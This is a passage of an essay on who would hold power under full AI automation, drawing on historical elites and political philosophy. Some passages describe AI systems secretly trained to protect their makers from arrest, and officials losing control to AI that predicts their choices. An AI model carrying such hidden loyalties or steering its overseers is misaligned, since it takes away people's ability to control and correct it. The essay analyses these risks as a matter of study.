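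A machine that can do all mental work can run a company, so shareholders would do nothing useful and would only stand between the state and the machines. Aristocrats once served the state as officers and officials, but machines could do those jobs too. However, governments routinely leave alone people they could do without. Nobody needs Ruth and Daniel Hallam, the invented pensioners, to run anything, and no official has tried to take their house. Officials need a motive to take someone's property. In Borretti's scenario, the motive is a war for national survival, in which owners go to court to stop the state from requisitioning their factories.

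Borretti then argues that the state would lose nothing by seizing the companies. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and pays 30 of it in tax. If the state took it over today, good managers might leave and investors might stop building, and earnings might fall to 25. The state would then get 25 a year instead of 30. If AI runs the company and works equally well for any owner, earnings stay at 100 and the state gains 70 a year. He compares the machines to bees, which go back to work after the keeper has taken their honey.

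A government can seize AI successfully only if the machines keep working for their new owner, and a company could have built them to stop unless its founders consent. Seizure also has to wait until automation is complete. Until then, people still decide whether to pay for new data centres, and a government that has seized existing ones will have trouble finding investors. A small country might not be able to seize much if the computers are abroad.

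Finally, competition between states takes control away from the officials. People sleep, think slowly and have a fraction of the AI's knowledge, so a state that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. Eventually, officials choose from options the AI has written, and the AI can predict which one they will pick. Borretti considers the objection that democracies have tended to outcompete dictatorships. He replies that all those contests were between humans, and that a democracy of apes would lose to a human dictatorship.

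This last step is the weakest, because it requires rivalry so intense that slower states do not survive. A country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can take a day to decide and still destroy its attacker. States could also agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions, and a state that had defeated all its rivals would have no competitor to fear. The step is also in tension with the previous one, which assumes machines obedient enough to serve whoever seizes them. Officials could presumably order such machines to keep asking permission. Borretti replies that even perfectly obedient machines would leave people helpless, because anything that powerful could exterminate them at any time. That may be so, but officials can be insecure without having already lost control.

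### How much power the rich have

Borretti says the crux is whether the owners of AI already control the state, in which case they would never let it expropriate them. He argues that "the rich just don't have that much political power", though he doubts that one essay will convince anyone.

Research on American politics gives him some support. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 possible policy changes with what people at different income levels wanted. The wishes of well-off Americans helped predict what the government did, while those of average citizens added almost nothing to the prediction. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the rich and the middle class wanted the same thing about nine times out of ten. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. Both studies count people such as dentists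 as rich, so neither measures the influence of billionaires. A billionaire might also lose many routine votes in Congress and still be able to stop a law confiscating his company.

Governments have seized companies in wartime, but the owners have sometimes got them back. In April 1944, after the retailer Montgomery Ward defied a wartime labour ruling, American soldiers carried its chairman out of his office. The owners had their business back by the end of 1945. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, and he returned the mills. Borretti could fairly reply that the Korean War did not threaten America's existence and that Truman needed the steelmakers' managers. But the Court based its decision on whether the president had the power to seize the mills, not on whether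 the owners were useful.

Russia fits Borretti's argument better. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the country's richest man when police arrested him in 2003. He had funded opposition parties, and he spent ten years in prison while the main parts of his oil company passed to a state-owned rival. Other Russian billionaires kept their fortunes and mostly stayed out of politics. The rich probably have a lot of power over a government that must win elections and obey courts, and much less over one that doesn't have to.

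### Roman landowners and their soldiers

Roman landowners are a possible precedent for owners who defeat the people below them and then lose to the soldiers protecting them. In outline, senators built great estates worked by slaves and bought out small farmers, many of whom became dependent tenants. Emperors then tied tenants to the land by law. Meanwhile the senators gave up military service, and by the eighth century western Europe still had its peasants, but its rulers were the descendants of soldiers, many of them Germanic.

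Historians would qualify nearly every part of this account. Nathan Rosenstein argued in *Rome at War* (2004) that small farms survived alongside the estates much better than ancient writers claimed. Most of the surviving laws that made occupations hereditary came from Constantine and later emperors, although Diocletian, emperor from 284 to 305, is often credited with binding everyone to their father's occupation. Diocletian did reorganise taxation around a register of land and people.

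In 332 Constantine ordered landowners found with another man's tenant, or *colonus*, to return the tenant and pay the tax due for the time he had been there. Tenants who planned to run away could be put in chains. A law from the 390s declared that tenants in Thrace, though born free, were "slaves of the land". Jean-Michel Carrié argued in 1982 that such laws were mainly a way to collect taxes and that scholars had invented a uniform class of proto-serfs out of scattered rules. Even if he goes too far, the state evidently first made these laws to meet the treasury's needs, and landlords benefited from them later.

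Roman senators lost command of the armies in the 260s, when the emperor Gallienus began giving it to career soldiers, but they stayed rich for about two more centuries. The historian Olympiodorus reported that, early in the fifth century, the richest households in Rome drew 4,000 pounds of gold a year from their estates, plus produce worth a third as much. This suggests that the rich can lose military power without quickly losing their property. Emperors seem to have found it easier to tax senators and employ them as governors than to replace them.

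The senators also helped make themselves dependent on outsiders. In 397, when the government wanted recruits from their estates, they got permission to pay gold instead. In 476 the mostly Germanic soldiers in Italy demanded land, a third of it according to Procopius, who wrote decades later. The commander Orestes refused, so they killed him and made Odoacer king. Senators still held high office under Odoacer and his successor Theoderic. The long war between the Goths and the eastern empire, which began in 535, and the Lombard invasion that followed ruined them. The Senate disappears from the records after 603.

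In Gaul, the old families lasted longer by moving into the Church. Sidonius Apollinaris, the son-in-law of an emperor, became bishop of Clermont around 470. A century later Gregory of Tours boasted that all but five of the earlier bishops of Tours had been his relatives. Other families went into military service and eventually gave their sons Germanic names, and historians can rarely trace them after that. Many senators' descendants probably stayed near the top as bishops and warriors. They could because kings still needed people who could write letters or lead troops.

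Chris Wickham argues in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) that peasants in much of western Europe had more independence after the Roman Empire fell than before, because landlords were poorer and weaker, and that lords brought many of them back under control only from about the eighth century. So the fall of one elite did help the people below it for several generations, because the systems for collecting rent and tax broke down too. But a general who seized automated factories and a robot police force might take over both in working order.

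### Families that recovered after losing their wealth

Some elites have come back even after losing most of what they owned. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) follows white Southern families after the Civil War. About half of the South's wealth had been in enslaved people, and between 1860 and 1870 wealth at the 90th percentile of white Southern households fell by 75 percent. Slaveholders in the American South received no compensation, except in Washington, D.C., whereas Britain's slaveholders had received £20 million when Parliament abolished slavery in 1833.

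To isolate the effect of losing slaves, the economists compared families that had been equally rich in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. They could match only some of these families to the official lists of slaveholders, so they also used surnames, since in any county some surnames were much more common among slaveholders than others. In a 2019 working paper of the same title, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson estimate the loss at about 38 percent, relative to equally rich families without slaves. By 1900 the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with the sons of those families, and by 1940 the slaveholders' grandsons had fully caught up.

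The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the economists estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived. Two merchants in the same state count as equally rich, even if one inherited a fortune and the other only debts, so the estimates could miss some of the lasting damage. The slaveholders' families also caught up only with other white Southerners. The sons had still not recovered about a quarter of what Southern fathers had lost relative to equally rich Northerners.

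Ager and colleagues doubt that special skills explain the recovery, because it also happened in cities, where the equally rich families without slaves were often merchants and manufacturers and presumably just as good at business. Marriage seems to have mattered more. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry daughters of other slaveholding families, particularly families that had lost less than their own, and these connections helped them enter trade and industry. In North Carolina, more than 60 percent of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. Political connections also helped, according to the introduction to an interview with Boustan on the American Economic Association's Research Highlights Podcast. Most planters had also kept their land, and they lobbied for laws that stopped freed people from looking for better-paid work.

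The Chinese Communists went much further. They confiscated landlords' land around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 they also tried to remove the advantages of educated families. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina and colleagues, 2020) combined archives with modern surveys to trace the old elite's descendants. The revolutions made people more equal for a time, but people whose grandparents belonged to the elite now earn 16 percent more than others and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. They are also more likely to think that hard work brings success, and they mind inequality less. Alesina and colleagues think families passed on these values when they had no property to pass on. Land reform killed perhaps a million or more people, so the surveys can cover only families that left survivors.

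A 16 percent advantage in pay is far from the dominance the landlords once had. It also became possible only after China reopened its universities to applicants from all backgrounds in 1977 and then allowed private business. The advantage came mainly through schooling and a belief in hard work, which would be of little use under full automation because nobody would pay for human work.

Marriage and political connections would survive better. A dispossessed family could still marry into one that had kept its shares, or ask a cousin in the government for help. But both routes work only if someone at the top stays rich and friendly. If the state took everything from all the owners at once, their children would be in roughly the same position as everyone else's. The planters' quick recovery should therefore give today's shareholders little reassurance. It may even be a warning, since it shows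 how much a fallen elite relied on having somewhere to start again.

### Rivals from the educated class

The owners of AI may face a threat well before full automation. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin argues in *End Times* (2023) that states become unstable when ordinary people get poorer while too many educated, ambitious people compete for too few elite positions. Some who miss out turn against the system and organise popular anger into attempts to overthrow the government. Such attempts rarely succeed without leaders such as Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, who had all trained as lawyers.

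AI could add to this surplus, because so far it does office work better than manual trades such as plumbing. The United States had about 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and about 4 by 2010. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 percent of legal tasks. If law firms stop hiring juniors, many graduates will have debts but no career, and their organising skills might help them persuade angry people that others will join them.

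Turchin's theory is hard to test, since nobody can say exactly how many would-be members an elite can absorb, and historians who already know that a revolution occurred can usually find some disappointed graduates in the years before it. Rich countries are also ageing, and young people are the most likely to join an uprising. But the timing is plausible, because educated people would lose their careers while owners still needed soldiers, electricians and dockers, who could all refuse to cooperate. The owners would be in most danger during those years. If they got through them, they would need far fewer of the people a clever organiser could recruit.

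A revolution led by such people might not end the underclass either. Lenin's party abolished the old aristocracy and then created a privileged class of officials with their own shops, clinics and country houses.

### How owners might hold on

Borretti treats the owners and the state as separate, but the owners might take over the state by holding office themselves or choosing who does. Southern planters did something like this within a generation of losing the Civil War, even though the Union army had occupied their states. If the same people own the machines and command the police, there is no separate state to expropriate them.

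The owners of AI would still have to fear one another. In 82 BC the Roman general Sulla won a civil war and posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He then auctioned their property, and his supporters added names to the lists because they wanted the land. Plutarch writes that Quintus Aurelius, who had kept out of politics, found his name on a list and said that his estate at Alba was hunting him down. He was killed, probably because of the property he owned.

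Owners could also try to keep control of the AI itself. Borretti thinks this is hopeless, because a state that does not let companies own nuclear weapons or fighter jets would not let them own autonomous weapons either. He also points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has no army. At present, a few dozen police officers could close any AI company. But the company may also supply the software in the state's drones and offices. If it has secretly trained that software to protect its founders, the drones might not carry out an order to arrest them. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the government could inspect the software it was buying, and on whether it acted before the software was in wide use.

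The East India Company lost its power to the state even though it had its own army. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with about 200,000 soldiers, more than Britain's own army had. Parliament tightened its control of the company step by step, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 it transferred the territories and the army to the Crown. The company's officers were British subjects with families and careers at home, and few would have fought Parliament for the sake of the shareholders. An AI company could do without such officers. The shareholders lost control of India but went on receiving a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock.

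That outcome depended on law, which might be the owners' best protection. Borretti replies that states respect property today only because people work and invest less when they expect to be robbed. Aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its controllers intend, would work just as hard after a seizure. This is a good answer to the economic case for property rights, but officials have other reasons to respect the law. They own houses, pensions and shares themselves, and a minister who helps to seize a rival's company by decree has reason to worry that the next minister will seize theirs. The Hallams might oppose the seizure too, if they thought the same decree could take their house.

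The protection is stronger when more people own something similar. If half the country holds AI shares through pension funds, a government that confiscates them will make millions of enemies. If 500 families hold nearly all of them, a law could take fortunes above a billion dollars and leave the Hallams' house alone. So the owners may have a selfish reason to let other people have a stake.

Owners of AI could lose much of their wealth even if the government strictly followed the law. In 1952 West Germany imposed a levy of 50 percent on the assets people had owned in 1948, above an allowance, to compensate refugees and others who had lost their homes in the war. Owners paid in instalments over about thirty years, which came to under 2 percent of the original assets a year, and many could pay out of income. The government did not use soldiers to collect the levy. A legislature that the owners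 of AI did not control could take their wealth in the same way.

### Lasting ranks and changing rulers

Even if Borretti is right that today's owners would fall, most other people might still have almost no chance of rising. Suppose a country has 100 ruling families and 10 million families with no wealth or influence. Each year one ruling family, picked at random, loses everything, and one of the 10 million takes its place. After a century, only about 37 of the original ruling families are likely to be left, but an ordinary family's chance of having risen in that time is about 1 in 100,000. Despite the turnover among the rulers, almost everyone else would have lived and died in the same position as their grandparents.

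Egypt had a rather similar order. The sultans' guards whom Hume mentioned, the mamluks, killed their sultan in 1250 and took power. For more than 250 years after that, Egypt's rulers bought boys abroad as slaves, first mainly from the steppes north of the Black Sea and later from the Caucasus, and trained them as soldiers. The ablest became governors, and several became sultan. Their sons, born free in Egypt, usually could not join the same elite corps, although some sultans passed on the throne. The people at the top changed every generation, but Egyptian peasants kept paying them and had practically no chance of rising to rule.

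Whether the rulers are secure still matters to people at the bottom, because rivals who need supporters may make concessions to get them. British parties competed for new voters in 1867, and Sparta offered helots their freedom when the Thebans invaded. Two owners fighting over a robot army would have less reason to bargain with the public, since neither would need people as soldiers or workers. They might still want people to hide them, supply information or refuse to help the other side, but they would probably offer much less in return.

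In Borretti's final stage, no human rulers would remain. Billionaires, generals and pensioners would all belong to the same underclass, even if the machines kept them in comfort.

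## Whether AI removes the reasons given for rule

People who defend great inequalities of power or wealth today usually say that those at the top protect everyone else, judge better, contribute more, need large rewards to do work that benefits others, or rightfully own what they have. They rarely appeal to birth, race or God's plan. All the usual reasons except rightful ownership depend on the powerful being useful, and full automation would make most people less useful, including the powerful.

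Suppose a woman named Clara Renn has inherited an AI company from her mother, who founded it. AI systems run the company, design its products and plan its data centres. It earns $50 billion a year, and Clara has never worked there.

### Protection

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument from protection in *Leviathan* (1651), just after the English Civil War. He thought people with no common power over them would live in constant fear of one another, so they had good reason to obey whoever could keep the peace. In his view, their duty to obey lasted "as long, and no longer" than the ruler's power to protect them.

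Under full automation, people would still need protection, but they would not need a class of warriors to provide it, because an elected government could own the robots. If Clara's company makes the software that runs the country's air defences, the country needs the software but not Clara herself, because the software would work just as well under another owner.

AI could also strengthen the argument from protection by giving people something new to fear. If anyone with a powerful model could design a deadly virus, it might seem safer for a few trustworthy people to control all such models. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, responds to this idea in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He accepts that the risks are real, but points out that some of the threats governments have used to take away people's freedom were real too. There were Soviet spies in America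 during the McCarthy period, for example, but Barak thinks they did not justify the loss of liberty.

A country can survive spies, though, and someone who expected a virus to kill hundreds of millions of people could reasonably accept much tighter control. Even that would be a reason only to restrict dangerous machines, not to put Clara in charge of restricting them, since inheriting a company doesn't show that she can be trusted. John Locke made a similar objection to absolute kings, saying that people who submitted to one for safety were avoiding polecats and foxes only to be eaten by lions.

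### Better judgement

In Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Socrates compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. They dismiss the one real navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, after decades of training in what is good. He would have barred them from owning land, gold or silver, because he thought property would turn them against the other citizens. Under Plato's rules, Clara would have to give up the company before she could rule, even if she were wise enough.

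The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a milder version in *Against Democracy* (2016). Many voters know very little about politics, because learning takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election. But together their votes affect everyone else. Brennan compares them to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The defendant has a right to a competent jury, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to a competent electorate. In one of his proposals, everyone votes and takes a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if better informed.

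David Estlund had already given the best-known reply to rule by the wise in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this gives anyone a right to command: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor has no right to operate on you if you refuse, even if she is right that you need the operation.

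Citizens cannot each refuse a war or a tax in this way, so somebody has to decide for everyone. Estlund therefore argues that political power must be justified in terms acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He doubts that rule by experts could meet this standard, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A test of knowledge might also favour people who share an unnoticed bias.

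Brennan agrees that knowing more does not give anyone the right to rule. He objects to ignorant people having power over others. That objection is harder to dismiss, because a defendant can complain that his jury is ignorant without asking to rule anyone. But someone would have to write the test of political knowledge, and Estlund's worry about bias applies to that person too.

Full automation would make it false that a few people judge better than everyone else. The software at Clara's company would assess the business better than she could, and any citizen with the same software could get equally good advice. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes some early evidence of this levelling, an experiment in which Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem. Without AI, better-educated people did much better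 than less-educated people, but AI narrowed the gap by about three-quarters.

A business exercise is weak evidence about political judgement, and AI does not always narrow the gaps between people. *How AI will change society* (Loury, 2026) distinguishes AI that substitutes for intelligence, which reduces the advantage of being clever, from AI that complements it, which lets clever people pull further ahead. Both may happen for some time, but under full automation clever people would have nothing left to add. Clara might still get better advice than other people if she kept the best model for herself, but her advantage would come from owning the model and not from her own judgement.

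### Contribution

The American economist John Bates Clark wrote *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) partly to answer the charge that employers rob their workers. He argued that under free competition, each worker and each piece of capital earns what it adds to production. If nine workers on a farm produce 95 sacks of grain and ten produce 100, the tenth adds 5 sacks, so competition sets every worker's wage at 5 sacks. The ten workers receive 50 sacks and the owner receives the other 50. Clark held that the land and tools had produced the owner's share.

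The Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw applied a similar idea to the rich. In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010), he proposed that people's pay should reflect their contribution to society, which he called the Just Deserts Theory. His *Defending the One Percent* (2013) imagines a perfectly equal society in which someone like Steve Jobs or J. K. Rowling creates a product that everyone wants. If 100 million people each pay $10 for something worth $15 to them, the creator receives $1 billion and the buyers gain $500 million in total, so it is hard to see who has been wronged.

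Philosophers and economists have objected that contributions are harder to identify than this example suggests. Baumann, in *Poor Arguments for the Rich?*, finds that Mankiw's theory does not specify which criteria should count, how to measure them, or what formula would turn a contribution into a deserved income. *Just Deserts?*, another reply to Mankiw, disputes the assumption that pay measures contribution, because pay also depends on bargaining power. A nurse with one possible employer may earn less than an equally good nurse with five.

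Under full automation, Clara contributes nothing if "contribution" means what a person does. If it means what a person's property produces, she contributes $50 billion a year, and people without capital contribute almost nothing. But a field grows the same wheat whoever owns it, so saying that Clara contributes in this second sense only means that she owns the machines.

Clara's mother has a better claim, since somebody had to found the company. But even she relied on public research and on text that millions of other people wrote, and nobody knows how to divide the credit. Crediting owners with later discoveries would be harder still. *AI dá všem luxus minulosti*, an article in the Czech magazine Ekonom, gives the example of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. OpenAI says its model received about 4,000 assignments and used roughly three hours of computing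 time per result. If the proofs hold up, an owner can order new mathematics without understanding any of it.

Well-paid professionals may need the argument from contribution more than Clara does. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) describe a class of Americans who are in the top tenth by earnings, by income from capital and by total income. This class makes up about 3 percent of the American population, a share that has grown since the early 1980s. The equivalent share in Mexico is less than 1 percent.

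In the essay's Italian version, Internazionale's *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), Milanović and Gilman write that this class has told everyone else that its members are rich because they studied, worked hard and made themselves useful, and that others can do the same. Few people could. Milanović and Gilman cite an estimate by the legal scholar Daniel Markovits that rich parents' extra spending on a child's education is worth as much as a $10 million inheritance. But some outsiders did get in, which made the inequality easier to defend. If AI did the professional work, the same people could keep their shares but could no longer tell others to get rich by becoming lawyers.

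In *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, Bruenig (2026) rather looks forward to this. He points out that physical strength mattered more before machines did the heavy work, and that intelligence has since become the main sign of merit. If AI made intelligence worth as little as quick mental arithmetic is now, fewer people would believe that the clever deserve twenty times anyone else's income. But he admits that people might keep the hierarchy and find another sign of merit, such as having bought AI shares early.

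### Incentives

John Rawls did not think talented people deserve higher pay for being talented, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he allowed it when it helps the people who have least. This rule, his difference principle, ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Suppose equal pay would give everyone 100, but if surgeons and engineers can earn 300, they work harder and the worst-off get 130. The difference principle permits the higher pay. It would not permit raising that pay to 400 if the worst-off stayed at 130.

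Mankiw makes a related argument about efficiency, that people have the right incentive to work when they earn the value of what they contribute. Both arguments assume that output depends on how hard people choose to work.

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked this use of Rawls's principle in lectures in 1991 and again in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). He imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not come home unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument may be sound, but the kidnapper is making its second premise true. Similarly, the worst-off need surgeons to earn 300 only because the surgeons won't work as hard for less. Cohen thought surgeons who really believed in helping the worst-off would not insist on the higher pay. He made exceptions for especially unpleasant work and for a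 reasonable degree of self-interest.

Rawls's defenders answer that principles of justice apply to laws and institutions, and that people may choose their jobs for their own reasons. Cohen's standard would be demanding to live by. Under full automation, though, much of this disagreement would no longer matter, because machines work without pay incentives. Clara's company would earn its $50 billion whether she kept all of it or a tenth of it. The difference principle would then favour taxing her heavily, since the tax could raise the incomes of the worst-off without reducing anyone's effort.

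A tax might still hurt the worst-off in the long run if it led Clara to spend on herself the $40 billion a year she would otherwise reinvest. However, a public fund could invest instead, with AI choosing the investments. The argument from incentives is much stronger before full automation, when engineers, founders and savers can still decide not to work or save.

Clara could also move her machines abroad. In *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, Basu thinks governments can design wealth taxes without weakening the incentive to work and create, but he too warns of capital flight if one country acts alone. That country's government would be in much the same position as the parents in Cohen's example, because Clara would be the one threatening to take the machines away.

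### Rightful title

Robert Nozick argued that people can be entitled to property without being useful. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that people are entitled to what they acquired justly in the first place or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. In his example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick sees no injustice in the result, however unequal, because the fans chose to pay. By the same reasoning, if Chamberlain gave the money to a lazy nephew, the nephew would be just as entitled to it.

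Full automation would not make any of this false. Clara can admit that she is useless, ignorant and unnecessary and still say that the company is hers. Anyone disputing her claim within Nozick's theory has to examine how her mother got the computers, land and data. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Nozick's theory requires people to put right unjust acquisitions, and he conceded that past injustices might be serious enough to require a more extensive state for a while. But most wrongs of this kind would lead to compensation, which Clara could pay and still be very rich.

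Nozick also limited what owners may do with things that others need. Someone who owns the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if it became the only one because the others dried up. But a researcher who makes a new medicine from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it, because other people are no worse off than if he had never made it. Clara's software is like the medicine, while the land and energy her machines use are more like the waterhole. So Nozick would probably not let a few owners of land and energy leave everyone else to starve. But his standard is low, because owners would only have to leave other people no worse off than if nobody could own such things.

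He later changed his mind about large inheritances. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he suggested letting people leave their children what they had earned but not what they had inherited. Under this rule, Clara's mother could leave her the company, but Clara could not pass on its inherited value to her children.

In Nozick's theory, the state exists to protect everyone's rights, so even a perfect title to most of a country would not give Clara the right to govern it. If she can buy elections or starve her critics, she will have a great deal of power, but she cannot use Nozick's theory to justify it.

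### Usefulness at the bottom

People without power have also based their claims on their usefulness. Socialists argued that workers produced the wealth their employers enjoyed, and American colonists refused to pay taxes to a parliament they did not elect. During the Vietnam War, campaigners argued that Americans old enough to fight were old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18. These arguments would not help someone who never works, pays tax or serves in the military. Ruth and Daniel Hallam, the invented pensioners, can at least say that they used to contribute, but under full automation their great-grandchildren might never have had the chance.

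People often ask why elites would keep everyone else around. In *What do the elites actually do for us?*, David Shapiro asks instead why everyone else would keep the elites. He thinks elites have mostly been useful for getting many people to put money and effort into the same project, such as the Hoover Dam or the Apollo programme. Crowdfunding already does some of this, and AI could help large groups agree on what they want and carry it out. Shapiro expects people to still want leaders for their vision, values and reputation, and to want an official they can dismiss or jail when things go wrong.

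Shapiro's answer assumes that the public would have resources to direct. Crowdfunding works because backers have money to spend. If most people had no wages or capital, they could all agree on a project and still be unable to build it, while Clara could build hers without asking anyone.

If the unemployed should have no influence because they contribute nothing, as people often argue, then neither should Clara. She can appeal to her legal title instead, but that protects only her property and gives her no more say in government than the Hallams have.

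### Letting AI decide

As the old claims to superior judgement weakened, people could claim instead that AI should rule because it judges best. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a possible future economy in which AI systems might give resources to people according to what the systems thought it made sense to reward, though he stressed how uncertain he was. On the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak compares this arrangement to parents who provide for their children and decide when to reward or punish them, and he considers it close to a benevolent dictatorship.

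One serious argument for rule by AI is that it could save lives. If an AI government would prevent a million early deaths a year, people who insist on governing themselves have to explain why self-government matters more than those lives. Some philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, hold that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power and that the best system is whichever one produces the best results. On that view, AI should rule if it would govern best.

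Estlund's question applies here too, because an AI might be correct and still have no right to rule. According to Grounded's *The Legible Few*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* similarly warns against assuming that technical power brings a right to govern. People who disagree about which human experts to trust would presumably also disagree about which AI to trust. They could check an AI's forecasts against what happened, but its record of forecasting unemployment would not settle how many jobs it is worth giving up for a hospital.

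People could also take an AI's advice without having to obey it. Suppose an AI gets 99 out of 100 decisions right. Voters follow its advice 90 times and overrule it 10 times, and they are right in only half of the cases where they overrule it. They end up with about 94 good decisions, 5 fewer than if they had handed over control, but they can still dismiss the AI if it goes wrong. Whether keeping that power is worth 5 more bad decisions depends on how bad they are and how much people trust the AI. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, there is a stronger case both for obeying the AI and for being able to switch it off.

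Someone has to train this AI and decide what it aims for. If Clara's company does so, "the AI knows best" could mean that Clara decides. Her decisions would then be harder to argue with than if she presented them as her own opinion, because many people might believe that her software is wiser than anyone in the country, though nobody would believe that of her.

### Losing the argument but keeping power

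The loss of every good reason for Clara's power would end it only if people with the means to remove her cared about the reasons and acted on them. Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It* says that, historically, the more extreme and lasting a concentration of wealth is, the more extreme the reaction. That may be true where people can react, but Egypt's peasants never overthrew the mamluks. Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, argues that social power determines who wins and loses from a new technology, which suggests that a powerful owner who does nothing useful may do better than a useful worker who lacks power.

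Communist rule in Eastern Europe lasted long after many people had stopped believing in it. In his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign in his window calling on the workers of the world to unite, not because he cares about the slogan but because he wants to avoid trouble. The regimes collapsed in 1989, after the Soviet Union made clear that it would no longer send troops to save them. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the armed police and soldiers waiting nearby did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

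The loss of belief mattered in Leipzig because the government still depended on people. Officials had to choose whether to give the order, and local commanders whether to carry it out. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, a court sent him to prison, and other commanders obeyed. A ruler can survive some refusals if enough of the remaining guards are willing to shoot, but a ruler with enough robots that obeyed every order would not need willing guards.

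The argument that rulers lose power when their reasons for ruling are bad would regain some of its strength if AI systems themselves acted on reasons. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If developers could make such refusals reliable, a ruler with no acceptable justification might be unable to get her machines to work for her. Nobody yet knows how reliable the refusals would be, and like refusals of illegal orders, they would last only until someone retrained the machines.

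Much would also depend on which reasons the machines acted on. A robot guard that checked only legal title would keep hungry people off Clara's land, because her papers are in order.

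## Moral and pragmatic arguments for equal standing

Suppose a man who has never had a job asks Clara Renn, the invented heiress, to support his right to vote. He could make the pragmatic argument that she will be safer and richer if people like him have rights, or the moral argument that he should have the same rights as her whether or not that benefits her. As long as owners need workers and fear revolts, the two arguments support much the same rights, so it seldom matters which one persuades people. If machines did all the work and guarded the land, he might have only the moral argument left.

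### Rights as a bargain

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought they differed even less in mental ability. He reasoned that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone should accept the others as equals even if nature has made them unequal. This argument works without any belief in human dignity, as long as everyone is vulnerable. Hobbes later wrote that a man whose power nobody could resist would have had no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. No king has had such power, because every king has needed human guards, but a ruler with loyal robots would come closer.

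In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans were so much stronger than American Indians that they imagined the Indians were in the same position, and treated them without humanity or justice. His own example therefore gives little reason to rely on gentle usage.

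Hume argued that rules of justice exist because they are useful. He thought they began within families and spread as larger groups found it useful to deal with one another. By his reasoning, the rules could come to cover fewer people again if one group stopped finding the others useful, though he did not discuss this possibility.

This is close to justice as mutual advantage, the view that rules of justice bind only those who can benefit or harm one another. Suppose two groups together produce 100 sacks of grain a year. If the weaker group stopped cooperating, the stronger one would lose *c* sacks, and the weaker group could destroy another *h*. On its own, the weaker group could grow *b* sacks. Without a deal, the stronger group has 100 − *c* − *h* and the weaker one has *b*, so a deal gains them *c* + *h* − *b* between them. Economists often assume, following John Nash, that equally skilled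 bargainers split such a gain evenly. The weaker group then gets *b* plus half of the gain:

weaker group's share = (*c* + *h* + *b*) / 2

| | *c* | *h* | *b* | Weaker group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need workers and fear a revolt | 40 | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| Machines do the work and owners hold all the land | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Robot guards stop most attacks | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Robot guards stop every attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

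The last share would still be zero if machines raised the harvest to 10,000 sacks. The owners might give away 500 out of kindness, and the weaker group would eat far better than before, but the owners could stop whenever they liked.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier based a moral theory on bargaining and tried to show that people who care only about their own interests still have reason to accept moral limits. His rule for dividing gains also gives an even split here. But he did not let anyone improve their position by making others worse off, because he thought people who make a deal under threat have no reason to keep it once the threat is gone. He would therefore ignore *h*, and the weaker group would start with 30 sacks instead of 45.

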